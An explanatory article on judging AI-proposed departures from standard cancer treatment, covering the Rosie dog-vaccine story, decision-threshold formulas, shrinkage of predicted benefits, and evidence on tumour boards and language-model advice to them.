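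Rosie had her first injection in December 2025. Dawn's *Tech entrepreneur develops AI-designed mRNA vaccine to save dog dying of cancer* reports that one tumour shrank by half and that another large one did not respond. Conyngham has put the shrinkage at about 75%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 adds in *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026) that microscopy showed many immune cells attacking the cancer.

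Rosie also received a drug that blocks PD-1, the same protein that dostarlimab blocks in people. According to The Decoder (2026), she most likely improved because of this conventional drug. Immune cells in the tumour would be consistent with either treatment. Even so, the AI may deserve some credit, because Conyngham says a chatbot had also suggested a PD-1 drug. R&D World's *ChatGPT, mRNA and a dog named Rosie* reports that much of the coverage also left out the tumour's grade. Without it, outsiders can't judge how long she would have lived anyway.

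Rosie's cancer returned after a later operation, and vets put her down in July 2026 as it progressed, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zeka desteğiyle Rosie için geliştirilen mRNA aşısı tümörü yüzde 75 küçülttü*. 新智元 blames the time needed to make another vaccine. Nobody can test that explanation, because it assumes the first vaccine worked. In August, Conyngham launched Gamgee (2026), a company that has raised $4 million and is testing personalised vaccines in dogs. Its announcement says Rosie entered remission but does not mention the PD-1 drug.

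A trial in people shows how researchers can separate the two effects. *These Melanoma Patients Got a Vaccine Made for Their Own Tumors* (Cara, 2026) describes phase III results for intismeran autogene, a personalised mRNA vaccine made by Merck and Moderna. One group received the vaccine with a standard immunotherapy drug and the other received only the drug, so the vaccine could account for a difference between them. Two years later, 82% of the vaccinated patients were free of cancer, and they were substantially less likely than the others to have had a recurrence. The trial shows that personalised mRNA vaccines can work, but not that Rosie's did.

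#### Why successes dominate the news

Suppose 1,000 people with advanced cancer each try a drug that an AI suggested, and none of the drugs works. If 2% improve anyway, because of another treatment or the natural course of the disease, those 20 people could be reported as success stories. The other 980 have no improvement to report, and many will have died, so journalists and doctors seldom hear about them.

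People who share success stories may also gain from them. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose products Conyngham had used, both promoted Rosie's story online. Her death received some coverage because she was already famous, but a dog whose first injection had failed would probably never have made the news.

### What separated the helpful departures from the harmful ones

The evidence behind a departure mattered more than how plausible it sounded. The rectal cancer trial built on a randomised trial in the same type of cancer with the same biomarker, whereas the case for transplants rested on laboratory work and comparisons with women who were less fit to begin with.

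What patients gave up also mattered. Coates had no other treatment he could tolerate, and the rectal cancer patients could still have radiotherapy and surgery if the tumour remained. People who refused surgery for curable breast cancer risked it becoming incurable while they waited to see whether a remedy worked.

A fallback is useful only if doctors can tell in time that the departure is failing. A rectal tumour is easy to see with an endoscope. Patient A has no visible tumour after surgery, so if A took encorafenib instead of chemotherapy, the first sign of failure would be the cancer's return, when a cure might no longer be possible. B's lung metastases are visible on scans, so a scan within two or three months could show whether olaparib was failing.

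Monitoring could not have made the transplant a sound choice, however, because the tumours often did shrink and the treatment itself caused the harm. Only a comparison with similar women could show that the transplant did not help them live longer. One patient's scans can help a doctor decide when to stop a drug, but to learn whether the drug helps people like that patient, researchers need to record what happened to everyone who took it, including those who did not benefit.

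## Weighing the expected gain against the standard treatment forgone

An AI's proposal can pass every check described so far and still be uncertain. The oncologist then has to decide whether the possible gain justifies giving up the standard treatment. The threshold approach, a method from decision analysis, gives the minimum chance of being right that makes a proposal worth following. This minimum depends on what the patient could gain and lose, so a 20% chance can be enough for one patient and far too little for another.

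### The threshold formula

Pauker and Kassirer brought the idea into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, by asking how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples of doctors judging this by intuition. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty that a lung lesion is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

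Djulbegovic and Hozo (2007), in *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?*, applied the same reasoning to research claims, and it works equally well for an AI's proposal. Let *p* be the probability that the proposal is right, *G* the patient's gain over standard treatment if it is right, and *L* the loss if it is wrong. The average result of following the proposal is:

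expected change = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive when *p*(*G* + *L*) is greater than *L*, so the departure is preferable only if:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the proposal must be more likely right than wrong to justify forgoing the standard treatment. If the gain is nine times the loss, a probability of being right just above 10% is enough.

Djulbegovic and Hozo used a trial in oesophageal cancer to show how much the threshold depends on harm. Investigators stopped the trial early because 88% of patients on radiotherapy alone had died, compared with 59% of those who also had chemotherapy. The combined treatment had killed 2% of patients. Subtracting those deaths from the improvement in survival leaves a benefit 13.5 times the harm, which gives a threshold of 7%. When Djulbegovic and Hozo assumed instead that side effects would kill 12%, the ratio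 fell to 1.4 and the threshold rose to 41%.

### Patient A

Suppose, for illustration, that encorafenib would cure 5 more people in 100 like Patient A than chemotherapy would if the AI were right, but 15 fewer if the AI were wrong, because they would have forgone the benefit of chemotherapy. Encorafenib would then offer Patient A a better chance of cure only if the AI were more than 75% likely to be right, because 15 / (5 + 15) = 0.75.

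The loss of 15 points is close to what trials have found. *Real-World Effectiveness of Adjuvant Oxaliplatin Chemotherapy in Stage III Colon Cancer* reports that fluorouracil-type chemotherapy raises survival at eight years by 10.3 percentage points over surgery alone. Adding oxaliplatin raised survival by another 8.1 points at ten years in one trial and 6 points at seven years in another. Together these gains suggest a total of 16 to 18 points, though this is only a rough guide because the results come from different trials.

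A's loss also depends on how deeply the tumour had grown into the bowel wall. *Impact of tumor and node stages on the efficacy of adjuvant oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy*, a pooled analysis of 4,942 people with stage III disease, found that oxaliplatin raised five-year survival from 73.0% to 77.2% in people whose tumours had grown through the muscle layer (T3), but had no clear benefit for those with shallower tumours (T1 and T2) or the deepest ones (T4). If A's tumour was shallow, the loss might be nearer 10 points.

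The 5-point gain has no such support, since nobody has shown that encorafenib alone cures anyone after surgery. It is an assumption made to give the AI's proposal fair consideration. The table shows how the threshold changes with these figures.

| Situation | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, starting figures | 5 points | 15 points | 75% |
| Chemotherapy helps A less | 5 points | 10 points | 67% |
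| Encorafenib is twice as good as supposed | 10 points | 15 points | 60% |
| Encorafenib prevents every death | 33 points | 15 points | 31% |
| A similar patient with stage II cancer | 5 points | 2 points | 29% |

The fourth row shows the largest benefit a drug could have. In one of the oxaliplatin trials, 67.1% of patients with stage III cancer were alive after ten years, so no drug could have saved more than about 33 in 100. Even if a drug saved all of them, the AI would need a 31% chance of being right.

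New cancer treatments succeed too rarely for 75% to be believable. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that of 297 trials designed to show that a treatment was superior, 118 (40%) did so. In *Treatment Success in Cancer*, the new treatment was significantly better in 42% of trials run by the drug company GSK and 25% of trials run by a publicly funded Canadian group. Some trials miss real benefits because they are too small, but specialists had judged all these treatments promising enough to test. The AI's proposal for A has much weaker support than these treatments had, and it concerns a group of patients for whom departures from standard treatment are rarely right.

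If *p* were 10%, which is generous, encorafenib would be the better choice only if chemotherapy cured fewer than about 0.6 people in 100. That could happen if both chemotherapy drugs were contraindicated for A, but neither is. The choice is closer in stage II cancer because patients give up less by forgoing chemotherapy. *Adjuvant Chemotherapy for Stage II Colon Cancer* lists gains in five-year survival of 1 to 5 percentage points from fluorouracil in four analyses. But these patients also have fewer recurrences for encorafenib to prevent, so the 5-point gain in the table is probably too high for them.

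### Patient B

Patient B has far less to lose. Suppose olaparib would add 4 months of life if it worked and take away the equivalent of half a month if it did not, through side effects and days spent on treatment. The threshold is then 0.5 / (4 + 0.5), or 11%.

Comparable trials in bile-duct cancer are scarce, but trials of late treatment for colorectal cancer give a rough idea of the survival gain. In Giuliani, Durante and colleagues' *Metastatic Colorectal Cancer Beyond Third-Line Treatment* (2026), a meta-analysis of four randomised trials, three drugs extended median survival by 1.4 to 2.6 months over placebo, with an overall gain of about 2.1 months. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* gives a median gain of 2.4 months across 54 trials of new cancer drugs approved between 2000 and 2016. Those drugs had succeeded, so the typical off-label attempt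 probably achieves less.

A gain of 4 months may be realistic, because it applies only if olaparib works for B. The trial figures describe whole groups, including people the drug did not help. If the average gain across a group was 2 months but only half the patients benefited, those patients gained 4 months on average. An oncologist can use either kind of figure, but multiplying a group average by the chance of responding counts the non-responders twice, because the average already includes them.

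The oncologist's estimate of B's chance of benefit, *p*, needs to account for two ways olaparib could fail. The tumour may have regained its ability to repair DNA, or it may still have the repair defect but not respond to the drug. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends the threshold formula to treatments that sometimes fail even when the diagnosis is right. If there is a 50% chance that the repair defect remains and a 40% chance that olaparib then works, *p* is 20%. That is close to the 23% benefit rate in the small group of ovarian cancer patients whose disease had grown on platinum, but the 50% and 40% are guesses.

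At 20%, olaparib is worth trying under the starting figures. If the gain were 2 months instead of 4, the threshold would be exactly 20% and the decision would be a toss-up. With a 4-month gain, olaparib would no longer be worth trying once the loss exceeded one month. This could easily happen if taking olaparib made B ineligible for a promising trial. Losing 2 months that way would raise the threshold to 33%.

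### Discounting a predicted benefit

Some AI models predict the number of months gained instead of naming a drug. The oncologist should usually reduce that number before using it, because people notice the largest predictions, and these are more likely to contain large errors.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decisions of every kind. In its example, quoted on the page *Optimizer's curse*, someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth nothing. The best-looking one will appear, on average, 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. If an AI's predictions had a standard error of 4 months, the best-looking of three useless drugs would seem to add an average of 3.4 months. The best-looking of 100 would seem to add about 10 months if the errors were independent. The UCL simulation of breast tumours switched off every gene in its map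 in turn, so its most promising targets may look better than they are for the same reason.

The correction combines the prediction with what the oncologist expected beforehand. If the expected gain was zero, the formula in van Zwet and Cator's *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) is:

adjusted gain = predicted gain × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the true gains the oncologist considered plausible, and *s* is the standard error of the prediction. Suppose the oncologist expected no gain on average, with a standard deviation of 2 months, and the model predicts a gain of 6 months with a standard error of 4. The adjusted gain is 6 × 4 / (4 + 16), or 1.2 months.

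| Standard deviation of plausible gains | Standard error of the prediction | Adjusted gain from a 6-month prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 4.8 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 3.0 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 1.2 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 3.0 months |

The adjusted figure is still uncertain. In the 1.2-month example, there is about a 75% chance that the drug lengthens life and a 6% chance that it adds more than 4 months. The 1.2 months already allows for the chance that the prediction is wrong, so the oncologist should compare it directly with the burden of treatment, without also multiplying it by *p*.

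The formula assumes that the prediction is unbiased, that its errors are normally distributed with a known standard error, and that the oncologist's prior expectations are accurate and also normally distributed. Each of these assumptions can fail when the prediction comes from an AI. A chatbot's estimate of "about six months" has no standard error, and a model's errors may be larger for untried treatments than for existing ones. If the error is unknown, it is safer to assume that it is large, which moves the estimate towards zero.

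The normal distribution can also make the correction too harsh. *A Social Network Analysis of Treatment Discoveries in Cancer* describes new treatments as slightly better than standard ones on average, with an occasional breakthrough. A normal distribution gives breakthroughs almost no probability, so the formula would shrink correct predictions of a breakthrough along with false ones. Strong evidence from patients, such as the disappearance of every rectal tumour in the dostarlimab trial, should override the correction.

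Trial results also need some discounting. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) analysed 23,747 randomised trials and estimated that an only just statistically significant result overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7. The correction is smaller for phase III trials against placebo. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) divides a just-significant result from such a trial by 1.15, so a 6-month gain would become 5.2 months. By comparison, the AI's prediction in the example above had to be divided by 5.

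Significant results from small studies can be very misleading. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with a 6% chance of detecting the true effect. Significant results from such a study exaggerated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them pointed in the wrong direction. If an AI supports its proposal with one striking result from a small study, that result may be wrong in the same way.

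### Toxicity, time, cost and irreversibility

Much of what matters to patients isn't measured in months of survival. *What Is Next for Refractory Colorectal Cancer CRC?* (Cherri, Libertini et al., 2025) reports that 93% of patients on regorafenib, one of the late-line colorectal cancer drugs, had side effects, commonly fatigue, high blood pressure and painful hands and feet. The drug extended survival by 1.4 months. Side effects made 20% of patients on another of these drugs, fruquintinib, stop treatment altogether.

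One way to include quality of life is to multiply each month by a weight from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). Suppose a patient would live 5 months without treatment at a weight of 0.7, or 7 months with treatment at 0.5. Both equal 3.5 months of full health, so the side effects cancel the 2-month gain. The weights have to come from the patient, because one person may accept seven hard months to reach a daughter's wedding, while another would prefer five better ones.

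Not every late treatment has this drawback. *Innovations in colorectal cancer treatment* reports that average quality-of-life scores barely changed over six cycles of trifluridine/tipiracil, a chemotherapy tablet, with bevacizumab. But by the end of six cycles, at about five and a half months, about half the patients on the combination had died or seen their cancer progress, so the scores may mostly describe those who were doing well.

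Treatment also takes time, which matters most when a patient has little left. The same combination requires an infusion every two weeks (*Cost-effectiveness analysis of trifluridine/tipiracil combined with bevacizumab vs. monotherapy for third-line treatment*). Olaparib is a tablet, but B would still need blood tests, scans and appointments. If these and the days of feeling ill took up two days every two weeks, B would lose about 13 days over three months, roughly the half month in the calculation.

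The decision should account for price when the patient has to pay. Giuliani and colleagues question the value of expensive late-line drugs that bring small gains, and an off-label drug may cost the family more if an insurer refuses to cover it. Nobody else can decide for the patient how much of the family's savings extra months of life are worth, so the oncologist should state the price separately from the expected benefit.

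Toxicity can also justify leaving out part of a standard treatment. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give a version of the threshold for patients whose diagnosis is certain. Treatment is worthwhile if the risk of the outcome it prevents is greater than:

threshold risk = *w* × *h* / *r*

In this formula, *h* is the risk of harm from the treatment, *r* is the proportion by which it reduces the bad outcome, and *w* is how bad the patient considers the harm compared with that outcome. Suppose oxaliplatin leaves 10 in 100 people with lasting nerve damage and reduces deaths by a fifth. A patient who considers the damage one-fifth as bad as death should accept oxaliplatin if the risk of death without it is above 10%. For a violinist who considers it four-fifths as bad, the threshold is 40%. In the pooled analysis, 27% of people with T3 tumours died within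 five years without oxaliplatin. At that risk, the first patient should take it, and the violinist could reasonably have fluorouracil or capecitabine alone.

Forgoing standard treatment can be irreversible, which is a reason to be more cautious than the basic formula implies. The National Cancer Institute reports that fluorouracil-based adjuvant chemotherapy saves lives mainly by reducing recurrences in the first two years after surgery. In some patients it eradicates the disease. A patient who skips it and relapses can no longer have it at the right time.

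Djulbegovic and Hozo allow for this by asking how much loss from a wrong choice a person could accept. To keep the average loss to at most *R*, *p* must be at least 1 − *R*/*L*. If A would accept an average loss of no more than 1 percentage point in the chance of cure, the AI would need a 93% chance of being right, compared with 75% under the basic formula. For B, who risks only half a month and can stop olaparib at any time, the extra caution changes little.

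### Alternatives to accepting or refusing

Clinicians usually have options besides following or ignoring the AI's recommendation. The main ones are to give standard treatment first, do another test, enroll the patient in a trial, or try the recommended drug briefly.

Patient A is suited to having standard treatment first, because A can have chemotherapy and then ask about the trial of targeted drugs that requires it. With *p* at 10%, replacing chemotherapy with encorafenib would lower the chance of cure by an average of 13 percentage points (0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 15). Having chemotherapy first avoids that loss and keeps the possibility of a later gain. No further test of the tumour is likely to raise *p* above the break-even point of 75%, and the oncologist could not tell from a short course of encorafenib whether it was working, because A has no visible cancer to measure.

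Delaying a drug does not always reduce its benefit. Cherri and colleagues report that everyone in the fruquintinib trial FRESCO-2 had already taken regorafenib or trifluridine/tipiracil, and fruquintinib still raised median survival from 4.8 to 7.4 months. But the trial included only people well enough to start another drug, and many patients become too ill between treatments. Earlier treatment can also make the cancer resistant, as B's oxaliplatin may have done.

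A test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer describe two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two, the doctor should test first.

Suppose olaparib would help 20 of 100 patients like B, and a blood test for reversion mutations identifies 40 of the 80 it would not help and wrongly excludes nobody. Olaparib would then help 20 of the remaining 60, which raises *p* from 20% to 33%. The test spares 40 people a loss of half a month each, an average of six days across all 100. Testing is worthwhile if the average patient loses less than that to the wait and the extra appointment. If the average patient loses three days, testing is the best choice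 whenever *p* is between about 8% and 60%.

The next table compares B's options, with supportive care as the baseline. It assumes that an early scan would let B stop an ineffective drug in time to halve the loss.

| Option for B | Average gain in months |
|---|---|
| Supportive care | 0 |
| Olaparib without a test or an early scan | 0.4 |
| Olaparib with an early scan | 0.6 |
| Reversion test, then olaparib if negative | 0.6, less the cost of testing |
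| Reversion test, then olaparib with an early scan | 0.7, less the cost of testing |

The last three rows differ too little to rank, given how rough the inputs are. But they support a short trial of olaparib, with or without the test, over taking it for months without checking. The stopping rules belong in the treatment plan before B starts.

A clinical trial that offers olaparib would give B about the same chance of benefit with closer monitoring. A trial of a different drug is harder to compare because B's oncologist would have to estimate *p*, *G* and *L* for that drug as well, and account for travel and any wait during which B could become too ill to join.

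### When nobody knows *p*

One objection is that nobody can know the probability that an AI's proposal is right. No study has measured it for patients like A or B, and a guess used in a formula can look like a research finding. An oncologist who wants to give a drug could also choose figures that justify it.

The oncologist still has to decide, and that decision implies a judgement about *p* even if the oncologist refuses to estimate it. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which varies in credibility, and the decision to act or not. Giving olaparib to B implies a belief that *p* is above the threshold. If the oncologist writes the figures down, a colleague can dispute them.

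A rough range for *p* is often enough to make the decision. Estimates of A's *p* might run from 1% to 40%, but all of them are below A's threshold of 75%, so the choice among them doesn't affect the decision. For B, a range of 5% to 30% includes the threshold of 11%, so the formula doesn't give a clear answer, and the reversion test and B's own preferences should carry more weight. Djulbegovic and Hozo found a similar overlap under their pessimistic assumption about the oesophageal cancer trial. The chance that the combined treatment was better was between 61% and 99%, and the threshold was between 11% and 72%, so they could not rule out that the investigators had stopped too early.

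Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argues that a claim is less likely to be true when the studies are small, the effects are small, or researchers have tested many possibilities with little prior selection. An AI that searches thousands of papers for a match between a drug and a mutation will often rely on such claims, so an estimate of *p* that takes them at face value is probably too high. Lowering it strengthens the case against encorafenib for A. It also brings *p* closer to the threshold for B, so the oncologist should be readier to test first and to stop olaparib early.

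## Taking the case to a tumour board or a second opinion

Colleagues can catch a misread scan or a misreported mutation, or suggest an option that both the oncologist and the AI overlooked. They find it harder to agree on whether to try a drug with little evidence behind it, and different tumour boards often give different answers to the same case of this kind. The oncologist will get more from a board that has the right specialists and is asked a specific question.

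### General and molecular boards

A general tumour board usually includes surgeons, medical and radiation oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and nurses, according to *Breast Radiotherapy after Oncoplastic Surgery*. Its members can re-read the scans and slides, agree on the stage, and choose between surgery, radiotherapy and drugs.

A molecular tumour board can be much smaller. *Molecular Tumor Boards* (Aldea, Rotow and colleagues, 2025) reports the consensus of 37 experts convened by the International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer, at least 75% of whom had to agree on each recommendation. They considered two members indispensable, an oncologist who specialises in the tumour type and a pathologist or biologist with expertise in molecular testing. The statement is expert opinion, and lung cancer specialists wrote much of it, but the experts intended it for all tumour types.

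In an interview with Fithian in *IASLC Recommendations Define Core Standards for Molecular Tumor Boards*, Aldea describes what each member of a molecular tumour board does. The oncologist decides which alterations to target and in what order to give treatments. The molecular expert judges whether the test was reliable and whether a variant is inherited, comes from the tumour or comes from ageing blood cells. A geneticist, a trial specialist or a bioinformatician joins when the case requires one.

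Koopman, Groen and colleagues (2020), in *Multicenter Comparison of Molecular Tumor Boards in The Netherlands*, found from interviews at eight centres that general boards choose between the main forms of treatment, while molecular boards advise on drugs for tumours with a targetable alteration. The table applies that division to AI proposals as a practical suggestion, not a published standard.

| AI proposal | Who should review it |
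|---|---|
| A choice the guideline leaves open | A colleague who treats that cancer, or a general board if surgery or radiotherapy is involved |
| A change of dose, order or duration | A specialist colleague and a pharmacist |
| Omission of a treatment that might cure | A general board |
| An off-label drug matched to a genetic finding | A molecular board, with the treating oncologist present |
| A treatment that contradicts trial evidence | A general board, plus a molecular board if the argument depends on a biomarker |
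| An unproven remedy | A pharmacist for interactions, and a research team if a trial exists |

The general colorectal board is the right one for Patient A, even though the proposal names a targeted drug, because the main issue is whether to give up adjuvant chemotherapy. Patient B needs a molecular board, because the case for olaparib depends on what has happened to BRCA2 since the tumour was sequenced. A molecular board can also help with the inherited mutation. CancerNetwork's *ESMO Develops Molecular Tumor Boards Guidelines to Standardize Practice* lists interpreting inherited alterations among the tasks ESMO recommends for these boards.

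### How often a review changes the diagnosis or the plan

Reviews of pathology and reviews of treatment produce very different figures. *Mandatory Second Opinion Surgical Pathology at a Large Referral Hospital* (Kronz, Westra and Epstein, 1999) covers 6,171 specimens that Johns Hopkins pathologists re-examined after another hospital's diagnosis. The new diagnosis made a major difference to treatment or prognosis in 86 cases (1.4%).

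Other studies report much higher rates because they count smaller changes or cover more difficult cases. *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care*, a systematic review, describes a study by Newman and colleagues of 149 women whose cases went to an American breast cancer board. The board changed the interpretation of the pathology in 29% of cases and of the imaging in 45%, and recommended different surgery for 52% of the women.

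Changes to treatment were also more common than changes to diagnosis in an American study of 269 people with urological cancers diagnosed elsewhere. *The effect of multidisciplinary team care on cancer management* reports that the board changed the diagnosis in 23% of bladder cancers and the treatment in 44%. For kidney cancers, it changed the diagnosis in 17% and the treatment in 36%.

Second opinions that patients seek themselves show a similar pattern. *Patient-Initiated Second Opinions* (Payne, Singh and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies from several specialties and found major changes to diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 10% to 62% of cases. More patients received different advice about treatment than about diagnosis.

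None of these figures shows that the second opinion was better, because the studies counted changes and did not follow survival. A pathologist can often resolve a disputed diagnosis with another stain or a genetic test, but a disputed treatment can only be judged by what happens to patients. B's oncologist should therefore ask for a review of the molecular findings before asking anyone about olaparib, because if the BRCA2 variant turned out to be harmless, there would be no treatment question to discuss.

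### Whether patients live longer

The best evidence that boards improve survival comes from Glasgow, where hospitals introduced multidisciplinary breast cancer teams in 1995. *Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival* (Kesson, Allardice and colleagues, 2012) compared 13,722 women with breast cancer in Glasgow and neighbouring parts of Scotland. Before the change, women in Glasgow died of breast cancer at 1.11 times the rate of women in the neighbouring areas. Afterwards, the ratio was 0.82. If the ratio would otherwise have stayed the same, the new teams lowered the death rate by about a quarter (0.82 / 1.11 = 0.74).

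Keating, Landrum and colleagues (2013), in *Tumor Boards and the Quality of Cancer Care*, surveyed 138 American veterans' hospitals about their tumour boards and examined 27 measures of care and outcome across several cancers. Only one measure was still associated with having a board after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Glasgow reorganised its whole breast cancer service around specialist teams, so the meetings may account for only part of the improvement. Keating and colleagues compared hospitals by whether they had a board, but a hospital could count as having one even if it met rarely or discussed few patients. Neither study was randomised.

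Before-and-after comparisons are even weaker evidence. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*, an older review, includes a study in which five-year survival from oesophageal cancer rose from 10% to 52% after a hospital started regular meetings. But the hospital introduced a specialist team at the same time, and deaths after surgery fell from 26% to 5.7%, so better surgery probably explains much of the gain. Results can also differ within one study. In a breast cancer study listed in *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice*, three-year survival in stages 0 to III was 73% with meetings and 48% without them. But women with stage IV disease lived a median of 13.6 months with meetings and 19.4 months without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

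Clinicians can reasonably expect a board to find mistakes, but its approval is weak evidence that a departure from standard treatment will lengthen a patient's life. ROME, described earlier, randomised patients only after its molecular board had approved a treatment for them, so it did not test whether having a board helps.

### How far molecular boards disagree

Several research groups have given the same cases to more than one molecular board. *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data* (Rieke, de Bortoli and colleagues, 2022) compares boards in Berlin and Heidelberg that worked from identical sequencing data. *A prospective study comparing highly qualified Molecular Tumor Boards with AI-powered software* (Bando, Naito and colleagues, 2024) summarises a Japanese comparison. Reviewers for TAPUR, the American trial of off-label drugs,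 had a second group reassess some of their cases.

| Boards | Cases | What counted as agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in the Netherlands | 10 | Choosing the same alteration to target next | 86% |
| Two TAPUR review groups | 107 | Full or partial agreement on the proposed match | 79% |
| Berlin and Heidelberg | 40 | Overlap between lists of treatment options | 66% |
| Leading hospitals in Japan | 50, simulated | Matching an expert committee's treatment | 62% (48% to 86% by hospital) |

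The percentages are not directly comparable. Two Dutch boards could agree on the alteration and still prefer different drugs. The German figure is a mean overlap coefficient, calculated for each patient as:

overlap = options named by both boards / options on the shorter list

If Heidelberg named three treatments and Berlin named two of them, the overlap would be 100%, although the boards disagreed about the third.

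Agreement rose with the strength of the evidence. In Japan, hospitals matched the committee in 88% to 100% of cases with strong evidence and 18% to 30% of cases with weak evidence. In TAPUR, the most common reason for disagreement was how well the evidence supported the drug. The boards in Berlin and Heidelberg made 25 recommendations for drug combinations and agreed on only one of them.

Rieke and colleagues also found that patients lived longer when they received a treatment that both boards had recommended. This is weak evidence that agreement identifies better treatments, so it is not a strong reason to consult two boards. Of the 22 patients who started a recommended treatment, only four received one that just one board had suggested. Boards also agree more readily on well-supported drugs, and patients have to survive long enough to start them.

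The German boards agreed relatively often about PARP inhibitors such as olaparib. But evidence for the match is weak in bile-duct cancer, and B's tumour has grown on platinum chemotherapy. If one board supports olaparib for B, another could reasonably reject it, so the board's reasons will be more useful to B's oncologist than its verdict.

### A tumour board that saw AI advice

Most studies of AI and tumour boards compare their recommendations after the board has decided. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) showed AI advice to a working board at the University Medical Center in Mainz, Germany, while the board could still change its decision. They ran two small language models, Google's gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary notebook computer, so patient data never left the hospital.

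The study included 17 patients with head and neck cancer. The board discussed each case as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed. After the board had decided, the researchers showed it both models' recommendations. The ethics committee had insisted on this order, and allowed the board to change its decision only if a recommendation included something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

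The board amended one recommendation out of 17 (6%, with a confidence interval of 0% to 29%). Gemma had flagged an incidental finding on a staging CT scan that nobody had followed up, so the board added a follow-up examination but did not change the cancer treatment.

The models were much less useful for recommending treatment. Gemma put the board's chosen treatment first in six cases and gpt-oss in seven. The models sometimes mistook a biopsy for surgery to remove the tumour, or ignored earlier radiotherapy. In five cases, gpt-oss required a PET-CT scan before recommending anything. Board members considered the advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for Gemma and 17% for gpt-oss. Several members rated each case, so these are not percentages of patients.

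Showing the advice after the decision protects the board from automation bias, but members may be reluctant to reopen a case they have just settled, so some useful suggestions may have gone unnoticed. Larger models, or models given the guideline text, might also do better. On this evidence, such a model is best used to check the file for missing tests and unexplained findings, preferably before the meeting, while there is still time to act on them.

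### Why a second AI is not an independent second opinion

An independent colleague can look at the original slides, examine the patient and question the case summary. A second AI usually receives the same summary, with the same omissions. If the prompt for Patient A leaves out the operation, ten models could all recommend a drug for metastatic disease. Different models are also trained on much of the same literature and, as described earlier, tend to fail on the same questions.

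Systems that present several AI "specialists" in discussion can have the same weakness. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TumorBoard*, call it pseudo-collaboration, in which the agents repeat one model's belief and amplify an early error without adding evidence. They tested several designs built on the same model on 360 simulated brain tumour cases, and scored each design from 0 to 1 on how well its recommended actions matched those of experts.

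A single model that planned and criticised its own answer scored 0.694. A group of agents that talked freely scored 0.708, so the discussion added little. The full system scored 0.772. It required agents to attach evidence to each claim and had a separate component that could withhold unsafe advice. The developers ran this test on their own benchmark, and nobody has shown the system helps patients. But the results suggest that tracing claims to their sources is more useful than counting agents that agree.

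A human second opinion can lack independence too. If B's oncologist sends a colleague only the AI's summary, which wrongly describes the cancer as "platinum-sensitive", the colleague may repeat the mistake, so the colleague needs the original reports.

### Presenting the case and recording the decision

The oncologist should present the facts about the patient first, then the plan written before consulting the AI, and only then the AI's proposal. The facts include performance status, other illnesses, medication, earlier treatments and any treatment the patient has refused. For a molecular board, they also include where and when the sample was taken and which test the laboratory used. The molecular board in *Real-world data from a molecular tumor board demonstrates improved outcomes* put the biopsy's site and date on a handout for each case.

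The oncologist's plan can also influence the board, so the chair could ask a specialist for an opinion before the oncologist presents it. The oncologist should present the AI's proposal with its sources and the checks it failed, so that members don't spend the meeting rediscovering errors the oncologist already knows about.

Aldea and colleagues recommend ranking the options by strength of evidence and including those not available locally. Aldea told Fithian that the report should label each option as standard, available through a trial or early-access programme, or off-label with a rationale. A Canadian board for bile-duct cancer, described in *Molecular Tumor Board-Guided Targeted Treatments for Biliary Tract Cancers*, prefers approved use of a targeted drug, then a trial, then off-label use.

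When an AI proposed the treatment, the usual report should also include the model's name and version, the prompt, the failed checks and any dissent. The table shows what the record might contain for Patient B. The board's decision is invented, and another board could decide differently.

| Entry | Patient B |
|---|---|
| Question | Should B try olaparib, and would another test change the answer? |
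| Patient | Age 57, ECOG 1, bile-duct cancer with lung metastases |
| Earlier treatment | Response to cisplatin, gemcitabine and durvalumab, then growth at eight months; growth after three months of FOLFOX |
| Molecular findings | Inherited BRCA2 mutation, second copy lost in the tumour; sample dates from before chemotherapy; no test for reversion mutations |
| Oncologist's original plan | A clinical trial if available, otherwise supportive care |
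| AI proposal | Olaparib, in the original answer and five repeat runs; model version, date and prompts attached |
| Failed checks | Omitted the growth on oxaliplatin; gave the 74% disease control rate as the response rate, which was 6.5%; relied on the 2022 guideline; missed the interaction with clarithromycin |
| Options, in order | Trial; off-label olaparib; supportive care alone |
| Decision | Start supportive care now, search for a trial and send blood for a reversion test. Offer olaparib if no trial is open and the test finds no reversion |
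| Reasons | Loss of both BRCA2 copies makes benefit plausible, no standard drug remains, and B can stop olaparib early |
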